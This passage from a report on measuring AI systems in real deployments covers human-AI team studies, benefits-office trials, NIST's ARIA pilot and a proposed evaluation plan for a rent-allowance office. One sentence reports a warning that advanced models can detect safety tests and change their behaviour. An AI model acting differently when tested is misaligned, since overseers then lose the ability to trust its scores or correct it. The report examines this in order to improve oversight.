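| The better of the two, tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where humans were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
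| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, as in the example of Dana's city.

How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

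In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and others to people beforehand. Those combinations did slightly better than people or the AI alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average.

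These averages are a weak guide to any one deployment because the results behind them varied far more than chance would explain. In Dane County, seeing the risk score brought no measurable improvement in judges' decisions. The averages suggest it should have helped, because judges made fewer mistakes about violent crime than the score alone. Chatbot users did worse than both the chatbots alone and people who looked elsewhere, a much poorer result than usual.

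The experiments also predate today's models, and only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, which are closer to how people now use chatbots. Stronger AI has probably moved many tasks into the last row of the table, where people working with the AI tended to be less accurate than the AI alone. This is not enough to justify removing people, because the law may require a human decision, and an organisation has to know in advance whether people or the AI would do better on its own cases.

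### Feedback, and two trials in benefits offices

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases without practice, and only ten papers included conditions that showed participants the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone. Without it, they scored 0.17 below. The difference between studies with and without feedback is highly uncertain, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

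Explanations may be useful when people can check them. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination scored 0.31 below the better of the human or the AI alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above. No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. If feedback does help, many real users get it late or never. A radiologist may not hear of an interval cancer for two years, and a judge never learns how someone held in jail would have behaved if released.

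This re-analysis adds no newer experiments. More recent evidence comes from single trials, and two in benefits offices reached different results. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. It suggested points to follow up and drafted questions to the worker and the employer. Officials rated it highly, and their work with it was substantially better than the work in historical records. But officials in the trial who worked without it matched them in quality and speed.

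The unassisted officials must therefore also have done better than the historical records, perhaps because they knew that someone would review their work. In a before-and-after comparison, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the AI. The assistant may have made different officials' work more alike, which would benefit claimants whose result depends on which official handles their file.

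The other trial tested a chatbot that explains programme rules to caseworkers. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that it raised caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on difficult cases. Use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Nava PBC, which developed the chatbot, evaluated it with researchers from Georgetown and Cornell Tech. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites what may be the same trial and adds that the help depended on the chatbot being accurate. The results may differ from Colorado's because the tasks were different. A rule in a long manual has a right answer that a caseworker may not know, whereas many of Colorado's officials already had their own banks of questions.

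Most products have no such trial. Lunde (2026) searched for evidence on all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US regulator had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. The search could have missed trials that did not name a device, and software that only sharpens an image may not need a study of deaths. Still, a hospital choosing among these devices will nearly always have to rely on evidence about their output.

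### The case for model-level scores

A developer can run a benchmark on a new model within days, before anyone depends on it. Every candidate model is tested on the same items, so a buyer can compare ten of them and keep the best two for a trial. Trials of all ten would cost far more and expose real people to avoidable mistakes by the weaker models.

Trials are also slow. The Swedish mammography trial took about five years to report interval cancers, and by then researchers had tested a newer version of the software. The chatbots in the British experiment were about two years old when its results appeared. Someone who waits for trial evidence on the current model may never get it, because the model will have changed before the trial ends.

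Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as instructions and tools, and C is the setting, including the users and the oversight. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes the question straight to the model. The other first makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines. Their patients will get different advice, although any test of the model alone gives both clinics the same score.

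Their own experiment also supports frequent model-level testing. When they gave three models the same instructions to help users check an answer, one did so almost perfectly, while another did not change its behavior. A procedure that works with one model may therefore fail after an update, and only a cheap test can be run after every update. None of the 16 benchmarks they examined scored whether an answer helps the user check it, an important gap that developers could fill without recruiting participants.

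Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) warn in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that advanced models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A high score on a safety test, whatever the test's length or quality, may therefore partly reflect the model's response to being tested.

Designers can make benchmark tasks more like paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

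That rise can save clients money even after they pay for checking. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 and an hour of checking it costs $60. A client who tries the AI first on 100 projects and hires a freelancer for the 59 failures pays 100 × $80 + 59 × $500 = $37,500, compared with $50,000 for using freelancers on all 100. At the 2025 success rate, the same plan would have cost about $57,000. But this assumes the client recognizes every failure. If the client accepts a third of them, about 20 of the 100 finished projects will be substandard. The index measures only AI working alone, so it doesn't show how often clients would make that mistake.

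### Counting injuries mile by mile

Some systems produce a steady record of outcomes, which avoids the choice between a quick test and a slow trial. Waymo, for example, can count its driverless taxis' miles and injuries and compare the rate with that of human drivers. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

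This outcome matters to everyone on the road, and no driving benchmark could replace it. However, nobody assigned the journeys at random, so the result depends on how well Waymo matched the human figures to its own streets and conditions. Deaths are also much rarer than injuries. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect about 2.7 over 270 million. At that rate, there would still be no deaths about one time in 15 by chance.

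An injury rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so the incidents would not have changed its injury rate. Because the rate is averaged over so many miles, it would also respond slowly to a fault in a recent software update. Regulators therefore need reports of near misses as well as the rate.

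### Proposals to make measurement routine

Most organisations do not have Waymo's data or a research team. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, wants to do some of the measurement centrally. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes its plan for a "testing sandbox", in which large panels of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. Participants would record where they got confused, corrected the output or gave up. Scripted chatbots would work through the same tasks, so that evaluators could see how far an automated test differs from real use.

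A "metrics hub" would turn the results into six families of indicators:

- how much people use a system
- how it fits into their tasks, including time spent on corrections
- whether it works equally well for different groups
- early signs of risk
- value to the organisation
- longer-term effects on society

The comparison with scripted chatbots could have revealed early the gap in the British medical experiment, where simulated patients did much better than people. But panel members doing stand-in tasks may work differently from a clinic's staff treating its patients. FRAME would also need a group that does the same tasks without the system to find out whether the system improves the work. So far, the forum has only outlined what it wants to build.

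The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has piloted a similar idea, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application was tested with fixed prompts, by people trying to make it fail (red teaming), and by people using it normally (field testing). The pilot report (NIST, 2025) gives example risk scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest).

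| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Guide to TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Fixed prompts made the first two applications look safer than field testing did, but they made the meal planner look riskier. One of the meal planner's prompts asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", which few people planning their own dinner would type. Because the scores differed in both directions, an evaluator couldn't convert a fixed-prompt score into a field score with a standard correction.

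The field score averages the risk implied by users' answers and by expert reviewers' labels, which often differed. Users' answers implied the higher risk for the TV guide (5.00, against 3.58 from the experts), while the experts' labels did for the travel planner (3.06, against 1.67 from users). The whole pilot had only 19 field testers, so these numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of the products.

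NIST continued this work in August 2026 with a draft method for designing such assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and in September with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. Neither document obliges anyone to run an evaluation. ARIA is also not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

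Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify systems based on outcomes. They argue that companies now have an incentive to say little about their systems' weaknesses, because publishing them helps competitors and anyone suing the company. New York's employers face the same incentive with their audits. A certificate could reward openness, but the certifier would need outcome evidence that hardly exists for most products. The certificate would also have to name the setting it applies to, since a result from one clinic may not hold in another.

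American law may already require agencies to measure more than they do. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) points to a 1993 law that makes federal agencies set goals and measure results, and a 2018 law that makes them plan evaluations of their programmes. Procurement rules let agencies test products before buying and require suppliers to prove their quality. If applied to AI, these rules would cover the whole service as well as the model.

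In practice, agencies rarely apply them that way. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses in 2024 that affected people's rights, and its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. One system that picks out travellers and cargo for inspection beat its target on every reported measure, but none of the measures covered accuracy or false alarms.

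That last example shows the main weakness of a general duty to measure, which is that an agency can meet it with figures that are easy to achieve. Ho and colleagues want independent evaluators with dedicated funding, and randomised trials for the most consequential systems. They also want to ban contract terms that forbid testing. A law school with its own experts on AI governance nearly accepted such a term when it bought a legal AI tool. Banning these terms would cost little and would also help buyers outside government. The other proposals depend on budgets, and the federal office that had run more than 120 evaluations for agencies since 2015 no longer exists.

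### A measurement plan for a benefits office

Suppose the city that pays Dana's rent allowance wants to replace its flag with an AI adviser. The adviser reads the whole application, recommends paying it, holding it or asking for a document, and gives reasons. The city's 120 officials each decide applications alone.

Before launch, the city needs a contract that lets it test the adviser, publish the results and delay updates until the trial ends. It then defines a correct decision in writing as the one a panel would reach with the full bank records. It counts wrongful holds and wrong payments separately because the first harm families waiting for rent money and the second harm taxpayers, who cover the overpayments.

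For three months, the panel reviews a random sample of ordinary decisions, including applications that officials paid without a check, so that it doesn't learn only about cases someone already suspected. The city also records how long applicants with correct applications wait for their money and how many decisions are overturned on appeal. The AI adviser runs on the same files without showing officials its output, so the city can compare how the AI and the officials each perform alone for each group of applicants. If the adviser misses many errors that officials find, the city can reject it before it has affected anyone.

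A lottery gives the adviser to 60 officials for four months, while the other 60 work without it. The lottery assigns officials rather than files, as in the Kenyan trial, so that what officials learn from the adviser doesn't carry over into the comparison group. Both groups take the same refresher course on the rules, so that an effect of training isn't mistaken for an effect of the AI. As in Colorado, the trial compares officials who have the adviser with colleagues working in the same months, rather than with last year's records.

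The panel reviews 40 random files from each official, or 2,400 per group, without knowing who had the adviser. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% takes about 1,440 files per group. The additional files are there because files decided by the same official are similar. Reviewing all 4,800 files at half an hour each takes 2,400 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

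In one week of each month, officials who have the adviser enter a provisional decision before they see its advice. This lets the city calculate how often they accept good advice and reject bad advice. The city analyses these files separately, since deciding first may make people more careful. It also records how often officials open the advice, because use may decline as it did in Los Angeles.

The main measure is the share of correct applications that officials wrongly hold. The city compares this share by age, sex, disability, whether the applicant has children, and whether they applied in a second language. It names these groups in advance so that nobody can pick a convenient comparison after seeing the results. Amsterdam corrected for nationality and then found a gap between women and men.

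For each group, the city compares the gap among officials with the adviser to the gap among those without it. Suppose officials with the adviser wrongly hold 10% of correct second-language applications and 5% of the others, while their colleagues hold 7% and 5%. The adviser has widened the gap by 3 percentage points, from 2 to 5. If each sample contains 336 correct second-language applications and 1,344 others, the 95% interval for that increase runs from about −1.5 to 7.5 points, even before allowing for similarities between one official's files. Reviewing 1,000 second-language applications in each sample would narrow the interval to between about 0 and 6 points. The panel therefore has to review extra files from the smaller groups and give them less weight when it calculates overall accuracy.

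This would stop if the city published its rules before the trial started and gave the decision to someone who did not choose the product.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Officials repeatedly pass on the same serious error, such as misreading one type of income | Switch the adviser off for those applications at once |
| Halfway through, accuracy is lower with the adviser and the whole 95% interval is below zero | End the trial |
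| The gap in wrongful holds for a named group widens by 3 points or more in two consecutive months | Pause the adviser and review that group's files |
| At the end, there is no clear gain in accuracy and correct applicants are not paid sooner | Do not adopt it, even if officials like it |
| Accuracy is clearly higher and no named gap has widened by 3 points | Adopt it, but keep a random tenth of officials without it each quarter |

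The third rule requires less certainty than the others because a wrongful hold can make someone lose their home, while a pause only returns officials to the way they worked before. With the extra files, chance alone would push the figure past 3 points in a given month about one time in seven, but in two given consecutive months only about one time in 50.

If the only benefit is speed, the city also needs a limit on lost accuracy, as the mammography trial had for interval cancers. It might accept faster payments only if the confidence interval rules out a loss of more than 4 points. The city first runs any later update to the adviser silently on the stored files. If the update wrongly recommends holding more correct applications than the old version did, officials keep using the old version.
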